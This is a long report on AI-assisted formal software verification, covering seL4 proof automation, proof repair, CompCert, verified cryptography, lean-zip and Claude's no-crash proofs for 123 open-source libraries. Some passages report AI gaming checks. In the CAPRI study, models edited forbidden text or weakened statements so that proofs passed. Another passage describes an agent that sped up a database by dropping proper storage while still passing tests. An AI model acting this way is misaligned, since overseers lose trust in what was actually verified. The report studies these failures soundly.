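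*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs Isabelle at every step. A small trained model generates 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries them all. Other tools repair some of the rejected steps and look for counterexamples, so the search doesn't waste time on false statements. The search then continues from the most promising positions. If it fails, the system hands the remaining goals to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover. The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It still proved nearly 70% on parts of the project absent from its training data.

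These percentages depend heavily on which theorems the researchers choose. Selene, an earlier system, proved an average of 27.06% of the 340 theorems its developers selected, and Zhang and colleagues compare AutoReal with that figure. Selene proved only 5.6% of He and colleagues' theorems. In *PROMISE*, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Selene with a newer model, and this version proved 54 of their 100 easiest theorems when given five attempts at each.

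Ahn and colleagues' system, PROMISE, searches old proofs for steps where the goal had a similar structure, and shows the model what people did next. It makes about 30 queries per theorem. With GPT-3.5, it proved 85 of the 100 easiest theorems and 40 of the next 100. With the newer GPT-4.1, it proved only 69 and 33. Ahn and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 followed their detailed instructions too closely to find better approaches of its own.

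A high success rate can also overstate the reduction in work. The theorems that He and colleagues' system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, because it succeeded mostly on short ones. It proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Staples and colleagues found that effort rises in proportion to proof length, so the reduction in work is probably closer to a third than to three-quarters. He and colleagues put it at 71%, but they measured how much the system could complete when given the opening lines of a correct human proof, and a person starting from nothing might have begun with the wrong lines.

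When He and colleagues used a commercial model instead of their own, each theorem cost about $4.10. At that price, trying all 29,125 theorems in their dataset would cost about $120,000, less than one person-year at the seL4 team's 2014 labour cost. But the model proved only 52% of a sample of 200 theorems. More importantly, tests of this kind leave out much of the work, because people had already worked out which lemmas the kernel's proof needed.

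*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published by the research company Galois in 2025, describes a test closer to a real project. A Galois researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to turn a 2009 paper on concurrent programs into Lean. Claude Code planned the work, wrote definitions, and stated and proved theorems, producing 2,535 lines of Lean by about halfway through the plan. The researcher still thought that doing it by hand would have been much faster. The agent often got stuck on changes that affected many other parts of the code, such as redefining a type that the whole theory used, and these are the changes that make maintenance expensive. It also occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments.

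Later models have made that verdict out of date. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The agents changed specifications and proofs, ran the checker and merged one another's work, and the project grew to 1.6 million lines of Rocq. At that size, rechecking the proofs took long enough that the developers kept track of the time. Researchers also have less need for special search methods like those in PROMISE. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving Claude Code a whole lemma and letting it decide how to proceed.

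The success rates on seL4 are out of date too, since they come from small models or models as old as GPT-3.5. He et al. asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove one seL4 theorem whose human proof takes three steps. Both models failed, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist. He et al. left tests of newer models working as agents to future research.

Results on other software suggest that such agents would do much better but would not prove everything. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications in 43 software repositories but completed only 27 repositories, because one missing proof leaves a repository unfinished. When agents could also write the code, they sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one, which is sensible if speed doesn't matter but less so for a kernel tuned to save processor cycles. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tested models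 on the designs of real systems, including a protocol that keeps processors' memory caches consistent. In November 2026, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties.

### Repair after a real change

Most tests of "proof repair" don't involve a change to the program. For example, *VerusWeave* (2026) deleted parts of proofs about concurrent programs and asked agents to fill the gaps. This leaves out the hard part of the reply capabilities case, which was that old facts had stopped being true.

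Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, tested proof repair on real changes. Their agents prove that the compiled code of a smart contract, a small program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain and often controls large sums of money, behaves as a readable specification describes. They tested repair on Safe, a widely used wallet whose original proof had taken 18 hours. They took Safe's code back three versions in its public history, then forward one version at a time, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair the proof at each step. They also tried two changes to the compiler settings.

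| Change to Safe | Source lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Human prompts | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back three versions | 11 / 58 | 3,216 / 3,917 | 1 | 1 h 41 min |
| Forward to the second | 24 / 10 | 2,468 / 2,445 | 1 | 44 min |
| Forward to the third | 28 / 0 | 2,821 / 2,020 | 1 | 39 min |
| Forward to the latest | 6 / 1 | 1,781 / 1,431 | 1 | 1 h 23 min |
| Stronger compiler optimisation | 0 / 0 | 2,380 / 2,221 | 1 | 28 min |
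| Different compilation method | 0 / 0 | 11,437 / 7,501 | 14 | 11 h 3 min |

Repairing the proof after each source change took 4% to 9% of the original proof time. A seven-line change affected thousands of lines of proof, but mostly because instructions had moved to new addresses. The agent needed new reasoning only where behavior had changed. Switching to a different compilation method rearranged the compiled code so thoroughly that the repair was "largely a new proof" and took about 60% of the original time. The researchers ran all their main experiments, including the original proofs of nine contracts, on two $200 subscriptions within a month. A developer paying for each use of the model might pay more.

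This is the best evidence so far that AI has made proof maintenance cheap, but it covers only one contract and three real updates. Ethereum limits contracts to about 24 kilobytes of compiled code, and the proof deals with a contract largely function by function. seL4's most expensive changes broke kernel-wide invariants, and none of the updates to Safe did anything similar.

Old proofs may also help less than they seem to. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to prove agent-written updates of short Python functions, with or without the proofs of the old versions. The model succeeded at the first attempt in 12 of 24 cases with the old proofs and in 5 without them. But the lasting difference came from one component, whose old proof happened to reveal useful facts about a library, and it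 disappeared when the model received those facts separately. For functions of 5 to 17 lines, a developer might therefore lose little by discarding the old proof and generating a new one. For a proof the size of Safe's, starting again would take most of a day instead of an hour or two.

Repair by AI also adds a new risk, because a model that cannot repair a proof may add an assumption or weaken the statement until the proof assistant accepts the result. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had language models repair 12 broken Isabelle proofs in 180 runs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of them the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. All six occurred when the model could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the body of the proof, it made no forbidden changes and succeeded nearly as often, in 29 out of 36 runs compared with 31.

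That restriction works only when the statement should stay the same, and real updates often require a new one. In a project that verified the controller for a pair of water tanks, for example, several small edits added up to a final version that Isabelle accepted but that no longer fully matched the original task. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this problem "theory drift". The xv6 developers partly avoid it by leaving most specifications of individual functions to the agents. If those specifications don't fit together, Rocq rejects the main theorem about the whole kernel. People still have to check that theorem and the definitions it depends on whenever the kernel is meant to do something new.

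## CompCert and verified cryptography: proofs in commercial use

Cheap proof repair is worth little unless somebody wants the verified product. Several companies have chosen verified software over unverified alternatives that did the same job, and their choices help show when verified software can compete.

### CompCert, a verified C compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can put an error into those instructions even when the source code is correct. The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that its C compiler had no such bugs.

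CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute INRIA, with a Rocq proof that compilation preserves a program's behavior. It translates C into machine code through a series of intermediate languages. For each step, the team proved that the new version of the program does only what the previous version allows. The seL4 team used the same kind of refinement argument for one kernel, but CompCert's theorem applies to every program compiled with it. For some steps, such as choosing which variables to keep in the processor's registers, an unproved program computes an answer and a proved checker accepts or rejects it, so the team didn't have to prove a complicated search correct.

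The theorem covers only programs whose behavior the C language defines. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives division by zero and invalid memory access as examples of what the theorem excludes. If a program reads past the end of an array, the theorem guarantees nothing about the result, so CompCert's users need another way to rule out such errors.

AbsInt, the company that licenses CompCert commercially, says the proof is 100,000 lines of Rocq and took six person-years. At the seL4 team's 2014 labour cost, six person-years would cost about $830,000. When the whole development was 42,000 lines long, 14% of it was the compiler's own algorithms and 76% was proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. A compiler may be easier to verify than a kernel like seL4 because each step turns one program into another, so there are fewer invariants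 that every part of the code must preserve.

CompCert has also been tested independently with Csmith, a University of Utah tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares what the compiled programs do. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The Csmith researchers found bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, which reads the C source, but none in its middle end, where compilers do much of their optimisation. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes their verdict, after about six CPU-years of testing, that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent".

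CompCert's weakness is the speed of the code it produces. According to the CompCert website, this code runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC 4, a free compiler, at optimisation level 1 on PowerPC processors. The comparison is lenient because level 1 is a low setting and GCC 4 first appeared in 2005. The gap with current versions of GCC or Clang, GCC's main free rival, is probably wider. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, a paper on adding optimisations to CompCert, acknowledges that CompCert's moderate level of optimisation puts off developers of less critical embedded software. In *Where does CompCert fall short?*, a discussion on the Rocq forum, one commenter guesses that GCC and Clang have had a thousand times as much engineering effort as CompCert.

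Suppliers of flight-control software have to show that the machine code matches the source, and many switch off almost all compiler optimisations to make this easier. CompCert's output runs faster than that unoptimised code. A supplier can also spend less on reviewing and testing the machine code, because CompCert's correctness theorem covers much of what those checks are for. The alignment tax could therefore be negative for an aircraft supplier, while a company that already trusts GCC would pay for a licence and get slower programs.

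### HACL* and Project Everest

Cryptographic code is well suited to proof because small errors can be disastrous and very hard to find by testing. Many algorithms use numbers too big for one processor register, so the code splits each number into pieces and carries between them, as in long addition. In one implementation of Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on secret keys, a carry went into the wrong piece. *The Aeneas Ecosystem* (Fromherz, Boisseau and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from cryptographers that this bug "would not be caught by random tests", presumably because it affects few inputs.

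Project Everest began at Microsoft Research in 2016, with INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University as partners, to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. In *Project Everest*, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues describe the main results in cryptography: HACL*, a library of algorithms distributed as C code, and EverCrypt, which combines HACL* with faster assembly code. The team wrote the algorithms in F*, a language designed for writing programs together with their proofs. The automatic solver Z3 handled most of the proof steps, and another tool turned the finished code into readable C.

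HACL* has about 245,000 lines of source, including proofs, and produces about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Ahman and colleagues round this to a ratio of 2:1 and compare it favourably with other projects. Part of the advantage comes from the solver. The team also wrote many algorithms once in a general form and generated several specialised versions from each, which adds C without much more proof. In an extreme case, 40,000 lines of source could have produced more than 3 million lines of C. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much harder seL4 was.

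The project took a lot of work to build and maintain. At the start, 25 researchers and engineers signed up for a five-year plan, with varying levels of involvement, and the team later grew. HACL* stayed on an old version of F* in 2017 and 2018 because the language was changing too fast, and catching up took nearly a year. Renaming a variable sometimes made Z3 fail on a proof it had found before.

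Many products now use the code. Firefox's cryptographic library includes around 17 algorithms from HACL*, and the Linux kernel's version of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, uses EverCrypt's Curve25519. Python adopted much of HACL* after a security flaw in its existing code. Python's developers needed code that could handle running out of memory. HACL* had not fully modelled this, so the Everest team had to revise both the code and the proofs.

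Adopters could copy the few C files they wanted without learning F* or replacing a whole library. The more ambitious parts of the plan did less well. The team never tackled the web protocol HTTPS itself and never finished its proof of the "handshake" that sets up a secure connection. The handshake code was complete, and Microsoft used it for a while before switching to Schannel, the standard Windows library for secure connections. A later project, Bert13, built on Everest's tools to complete the proof for a new implementation.

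Everest's work on parsers, the code that reads incoming data, was unexpectedly successful. Since 2021, a verified parser has checked the headers of every message that passes through the network virtualisation software in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's product teams allowed at most a 2% loss of throughput, and the verified parsers met that limit. Some were faster than the code they replaced, because they avoided copying data.

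### Fiat Cryptography and SymCrypt

Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, reduces the work of proof by verifying a code generator. An engineer supplies a prime number, and the generator produces code for arithmetic with that prime. Because the proof covers the generator, a new prime doesn't need a new proof. An overview of verified libraries from the OpenSSL Conference lists C, Rust and Go as the generator's output languages. BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Google's Chrome browser, includes code from Fiat. When Everest's C version of Curve25519 came out, it was faster than Fiat's, so generating code automatically may make it somewhat slower.

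Ordinary engineers write the code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library for Windows, Azure Linux and Xbox, and other people write the proofs. SymCrypt was mostly in C when Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would rewrite the library in Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company verifies the new code. A tool called Aeneas translates each Rust function into Lean. If the Rust function changes an array in place, the Lean version takes the old array and returns a new one. The proof then doesn't have to track which parts of the program share memory, a task that makes C code expensive to verify.

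The specification is an almost line-by-line translation of the official standard into Lean. Engineers can run it on the standard's published test cases and compare the two texts. AI agents then write proofs that the translated Rust code gives the same results as the specification for every valid input. The trusted base still includes Aeneas and small models of the special processor instructions the code uses.

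The first release contains complete proofs for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a newer method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The preview versions of Windows already use the code. Microsoft writes that agents can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it gives no figures for effort or speed. A talk published by Lean (2026) quotes a stronger claim from Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

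Other organisations have adopted similar methods. AppleInsider reports that Apple verified optimised post-quantum code for its own processors. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using translators such as Aeneas with two commercial AI provers on other production code. Signal plans to use Aeneas for its messaging protocol. As recently as 2025, the verified cryptography company Cryspen still needed many hand-written proofs for a 16,000-line Rust code base (Cryspen, 2025).

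### How a proof can make code faster

A proof doesn't slow a program down, because it isn't part of the program that runs. If the theorem only constrains the results, engineers can specify a slow, simple version and then use any fast, complicated version that they prove always gives the same results.

Ahman and colleagues expected few companies to accept slower cryptography in return for a proof. They worked on AES-GCM, which protects over 91% of secure web traffic. Their first assembly version was 6.5 times slower than the one in OpenSSL, the standard unverified library, so they verified OpenSSL's code, which keeps the processor busy by processing six blocks of data at once and encrypting 12 blocks ahead of the step that guards against tampering. The verified version matches or beats OpenSSL's speed, but verifying it took a lot of work. One researcher spent two days convinced the code was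 wrong in a rare case before finding a proof that it was right.

Proof can also make companies willing to use an optimisation they would otherwise avoid. In 2017, researchers published a faster version of Curve25519 that used new Intel instructions to handle two chains of carries at once. Mozilla and WireGuard were interested, but became less enthusiastic when testing uncovered several bugs. The Everest team then built and verified its own version, which was the fastest known at the time, and both organisations adopted it.

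The team later found a way to avoid verifying such complicated code directly. They wrote AES-GCM with its instructions in a simple order, which took a third as many lines of proof, and then rearranged them using transformations they had proved safe. A search program tried different arrangements for each generation of processor and found versions up to 27% faster than OpenSSL's. Without proofs, maintaining a separate version for every processor would be impractical. The team had not deployed these versions, so the result shows what proof makes possible but doesn't show whether customers want it.

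Amazon's engineers have both verified and optimised code used in its products. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, by Kostic, Becker and colleagues, reports that their verified ML-KEM code runs 2.08 to 2.78 times faster on the company's Graviton processors. Amazon also uses SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects people's privacy in published statistics. According to Lean's talk, SampCert is more than twice as fast as an unverified library for one common type of noise.

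### lean-zip: optimisation by AI agents

lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and proved, shows how this works when AI also does the optimising. As Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, explains, agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after every change. If the proof failed, the agents had to fix it before they could keep the change. Nobody had to inspect each rewrite in detail.

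The compression library lean-zip is written in Lean, which was best known for checking mathematics. In a benchmark that the project's leader, Kim Morrison, published in July 2026, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, 21% less time than the 5.77 seconds a Rust implementation took. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

The proof restricts the agents only on the properties that the theorem states. A program that stored everything uncompressed would satisfy lean-zip's main theorem and run very fast, so the developers also have to measure how small the output is. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data properly, and the database still passed the tests. A proof would have prevented this only if someone had specified that the database must keep its data.

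The bugs that fuzzing found in lean-zip were also outside the proof, in the archive reader and the Lean runtime. kirancodes.me compares this to CompCert, where Csmith found bugs only in the unproved parts. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists recent fixes to zlib, the standard C compression library, which is unverified. One fix was for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Claude Opus 5.5 found another of the listed bugs. AI is therefore making unverified software safer too, which reduces the advantage of a proof.

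lean-zip's speed isn't typical of everything written in Lean. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineer Adam Langley describes writing a decoder for Zstandard, another compression format. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of its decoding table, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Fast decoders rely on facts like these to skip checks while they run. But the models had to change the code that built the table to make it easier to prove, and the decoder was 10 times slower than the standard tool. Langley also tried replacing Lean functions with optimised assembly and proving the two equivalent, but this worked only for tiny functions. AI had made the proofs cheap, but fast verified code still took far more work.

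### Which parts of an AI system are similar

The most successful of these projects verified components that were small compared with the products around them. Most of the components had a specification that somebody else had written and that rarely changed, such as the C standard or a published encryption algorithm. Azure's parsers were an exception, because the Everest team had to read and test old code to discover which formats it accepted for more than a hundred kinds of message. Ahman and colleagues call this work "specification archaeology", and it would be a normal part of verifying most commercial software.

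The components also had many users, and failures in them were costly. But the companies that adopted HACL* mostly didn't pay for its proofs. Mozilla spent engineering time integrating the code, while Microsoft Research and its partners paid for most of the research. HACL* therefore shows that verified software can compete once it exists, but not that a company could recover the cost of creating it. SymCrypt is better evidence of that, because Microsoft is paying to verify its own code. But Microsoft can spread the cost over every copy of Windows, and few AI start-ups could spread it as widely.

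Some parts of an AI product have the same advantages.

| Part of an AI system | Small | Stable, agreed specification | Shared by many developers | Costly failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of traffic and model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parsers for files and messages | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | Yes, if designed that way | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Permission system | Yes | No, rules differ between companies | Partly | Yes |
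| Basic arithmetic on AI chips | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Software that serves the model's answers | No | No | Partly | Sometimes |
| The model itself | No | No | Varies | Yes |

Encryption is the easiest case, since an AI developer can use HACL* or SymCrypt without paying for a new proof. Developers could also reuse verified sandboxes and parsers if they shared the cost of the proofs. A permission system is harder to share because each company has its own rules. Developers could verify a common program that enforces the rules, but each company would still have to check that its rules express what it wants.

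Arithmetic on AI chips may be the most commercially interesting case. Training and running a model depend heavily on a few operations, such as matrix multiplication, so making them even slightly faster could save a large developer a lot of money. Proofs could let AI agents optimise this code as aggressively as they optimised lean-zip. But chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A fast version may not match the simple one exactly, so the theorem would have to state how much error is acceptable. That limit is difficult to choose because it depends on how rounding errors affect the finished model.

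## Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Specialists on the HACL* team spent years verifying one family of cryptographic code. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up that develops AI for program verification, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing libraries within weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to such proofs was the years of expert effort they took, and that language models have removed it.

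The libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software. They include parsers for common file formats, which AI products use as much as other software does. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes formal verification before this project as "too expensive for almost everyone". The project kept its costs down partly by choosing a property that was easy to state.

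### From a fuzz test to a theorem

To fuzz a library, developers write short programs that serve as entry points into it. Each program takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to one of the library's functions.

Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points and replaced the fuzzer with a proof. For each program P, the theorem says roughly this:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when it runs on x, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

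An assertion is a check in code that stops the program if something the programmers consider impossible happens. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

With this choice, the specification took almost no work, because the libraries' developers had already written the fuzz tests and "exits normally" means the same thing for every program. Azure's parsers, by contrast, had no ready-made specification.

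The theorem is about the compiled program rather than its C source, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the proof. The team compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor instruction set. The resulting file also contains musl, a small version of the standard C library, which handles jobs such as allocating memory. A mathematical model describes how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux responds to the program's requests.

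Claude then has to show that nothing goes wrong at any instruction. For code that runs straight through, this means following the model one step at a time. Loops are harder, because the proof has to cover any number of repetitions.

Suppose a parser reads quoted text one byte at a time until it finds the closing quotation mark. The proof needs an invariant, which here is that the parser's position is never past the end of the input. If the code checks for the end before each read, the invariant is true at the start and stays true after every step, so by induction it holds for inputs of any length. If the code checks only for the closing mark, Claude can't complete the proof, because the parser would read past the end of an input that has no closing mark. The step where the proof fails shows Claude where the bug is and what kind of input triggers it.

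Rocq checks each finished proof, so nobody has to read it. When a bug blocks a proof, Claude patches the program and proves the new version. The theorem then applies to the patched program, and people who run the old version remain exposed to the bug until the library's maintainers accept the fix and users install it.

### What Claude proved and what it found

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries, or about two per library. Like the fuzz tests, the proofs don't cover any part of a library that those entry points never reach.

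The checked proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the amount Claude wrote at a billion lines, more than five for each line in the finished proofs. According to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. At 600,000 lines each, proofs for 239 programs would total only 143 million lines, which is consistent with the 180 million if some programs needed much longer proofs.

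cJSON, a library that reads and writes the JSON data format, is a striking case. Its 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. seL4's refinement proofs had 19.

Much of the difference arises because the theorem covers the whole compiled program. A few hundred lines of C would normally compile to at most a few thousand instructions, so most of an 18,000-instruction program is code from elsewhere, such as musl. The proof also has to deal with details that a proof about C can ignore, such as which register holds a value and where the program saved that register's old contents. And since a proof's length doesn't affect whether Rocq accepts it, Claude had little reason to be brief. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how hard the work was.

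The attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, even in libraries whose developers took testing seriously enough to join OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Finding these bugs is probably the project's most immediate benefit, since fixing them helps users whether or not they care about the proofs.

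The absence of crashes is a much weaker property than seL4's functional correctness. A JSON parser could satisfy the theorem and still reject every file or return the wrong numbers. The project tried to prove more in two cases. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the public standard for that compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, and used a tool called Verus to prove that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves.

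That description could itself be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were all known edge cases. The project therefore still relied on testing, but used it to check the specification instead of the code.

In *Formalizing CPython*, a paper on a separate project, Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice CPython's code defines it. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's C functions into Lean, test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent, which had not written the translation, had to accept the result. By November 2026, such reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter, and the project had produced 613,318 lines of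 Lean.

It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But these theorems are about the Lean copies. If a copy differs from the C code in a case the tests missed, the theorem may not hold for the real program. Proofs about compiled code avoid this risk, though they need far more lines.

### From RISC-V to the machines people use

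The theorems hold for a model of a RISC-V machine running a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time). Most people run these libraries on other processors, with a different C library. They also usually load the library as a separate file when a program starts, whereas the project combined everything into one file in advance. Faulty hardware could also break the guarantee.

The restriction to one thread matters a lot for AI because software that serves a model's answers handles many requests at once. When threads share memory, their steps can interleave in an enormous number of orders and interfere with each other. A proof for one thread doesn't rule out this interference. A developer could still use the method for a file parser that runs alone in its own process, where no other thread can touch its memory.

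Moving the method to ordinary computers is harder than changing the instruction set in the model. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began trying this in mid-September 2026, using frontier models guided by human experts. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a Lean proof about a complete program that runs on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and uses glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes this is the first published proof to follow such a program from start to finish.

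Much of the difficulty comes from glibc. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. Glibc also selects among several versions of its basic functions, depending on the processor. In musl, strcmp, a function that compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions with four jumps. The version glibc used on Zellic's machine had 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it was designed to compare many bytes at once.

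The resulting theorem applies only with the same processor model as Zellic's test machine, no interference from outside the program, and a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory. On a different processor, glibc might use another strcmp that the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, although it limits what the program can do before crashing. It guarantees a specified ending only for runs that reach the program's own code.

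Still, in six weeks the team built a working model from scratch and completed a proof about a real program. Later proofs can reuse the model and much of the proof machinery, so the next one should take less work. Nobody has yet shown that the method scales on x86 as it did on RISC-V.

Another approach is to do without the compiler. zkSecurity, which specialises in cryptographic proofs, describes having Claude Code write RISC-V assembly language and prove it correct in Lean. The programs are for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly without revealing the private data involved. That secrecy makes the cause of a failure very hard to find, so getting the program right first time is worthwhile. The method follows a 2013 research paper, but its author had put off trying it because writing the proofs by hand was laborious.

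AI agents can also prove more complex properties than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used them to prove the security of the Signal messaging protocol's compiled code. This took 6.5 million lines of Lean and a much longer specification than the absence of crashes needs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification and modelling have now replaced proof as the bottleneck. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries so quickly partly because the property they chose let them avoid most of that work.

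### What a proof costs in tokens

When people wrote proofs, project managers measured the effort in person-months. For proofs written by AI, *Please measure verification burden* suggests counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and users pay for. The essay says that even for human proofs, estimates have rested on anecdotes and "massive confidence intervals on napkins".

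Another Anthropic project gives a rough conversion from lines to tokens. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines along the way. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents output 6 billion tokens, or about 460 per line. Most of these tokens were presumably reasoning and failed attempts, because a line of Lean is usually only a few dozen tokens long.

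The table below applies that rate to the 123 libraries, assuming a price of $10 per million output tokens. The low estimate assumes the 13 million lines are finished proof, so it multiplies the rate by the 180 million checked lines. The high estimate assumes they are everything Claude wrote, so it multiplies the rate by the full billion lines. For cJSON, the high estimate also assumes that Claude discarded the same share of lines as in the whole project.

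| Rough estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for cJSON | 290 million | 1.6 billion |
| Cost for cJSON | $2,900 | $16,000 |
| Tokens for the whole project | 83 billion | 460 billion |
| Cost for the whole project | $830,000 | $4.6 million |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Proofs about machine code are more repetitive than proofs in number theory, so they may need fewer tokens per line. But agents also read a lot of text, which costs money too, and the table leaves out the cost of the people who set up the project and built its tools.

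Even the high estimate compares well with human labour. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that seL4's proof, which took 20 person-years, required half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, cJSON's 391 lines would take nearly 200 person-days and cost about $125,000 at the seL4 team's 2014 labour cost. That is probably too high, because proof effort on seL4 rose faster than program size, so a small program should be cheaper per line. On the other hand, the seL4 proof left out the compiler and the C library, which Claude's proof covered. The two proofs also establish different properties, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

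Kleppmann argued that for most software, the expected cost of bugs had been lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them. At a few thousand dollars per program, proofs would be worth the cost for a parser that millions of people use. They might not be for a small company's internal tool, which few attackers would target.

Checking the proofs also takes computing time. If Rocq processes 100 lines a second on one processor core, which is only a guess, it would need just under two hours for cJSON and about three weeks for all 180 million lines. The libraries can be checked separately, so a company with hundreds of cores could finish them all within hours. The time matters more when a developer changes the code every day.

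The cost fell during the project for two reasons. Opus 5.5 could do the work more cheaply than Opus 5, and Claude could reuse parts of one proof in others. Every program in the project runs on the same modelled machine, and many call the same functions in musl. For instance, once Claude has proved that the memory allocator never hands out the same block twice, it can use that fact in the proof of every program that contains the allocator.

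If the shared work costs F and each program needs a further v of its own, the average cost of n programs is

F / n + v

With enough programs, the first term becomes negligible. This favours a large project over a single developer who wants one proof, unless somebody publishes the shared part for others to use. Sharing is somewhat harder with compiled code than with source code, because a compiler may put the same function at a different address in each program, or merge it into the code that calls it. A proof written for one fixed address then needs adapting for another.

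### The forecasts for OpenSSL and Nix

Theorem estimates that AI's capability at this work doubles about every two months, which would mean a 64-fold increase in a year. It has forecast that verifying OpenSSL, the standard library for encrypted connections, would cost about $220,000. It also expects that by the end of 2027, about $134 million could pay for proofs covering 95% of the machine code in the Nix software collection, a large catalogue of packages for Linux and macOS.

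Theorem has something to gain from these forecasts. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes it as a start-up that sells verification tools to engineers. Its founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, are both credited on Anthropic's report. It does have a record of fast work. In February 2026, Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. People spent about two days on it, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. That 350-fold saving in human labour does not account for the price of computing.

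The $220,000 figure for OpenSSL looks plausible if cost rises in proportion to program size. If OpenSSL compiles to about a million instructions, it is 56 times as large as a program of 18,000 instructions. At the token costs estimated above, its proof would cost between $150,000 and $860,000, which puts $220,000 near the low end of the range.

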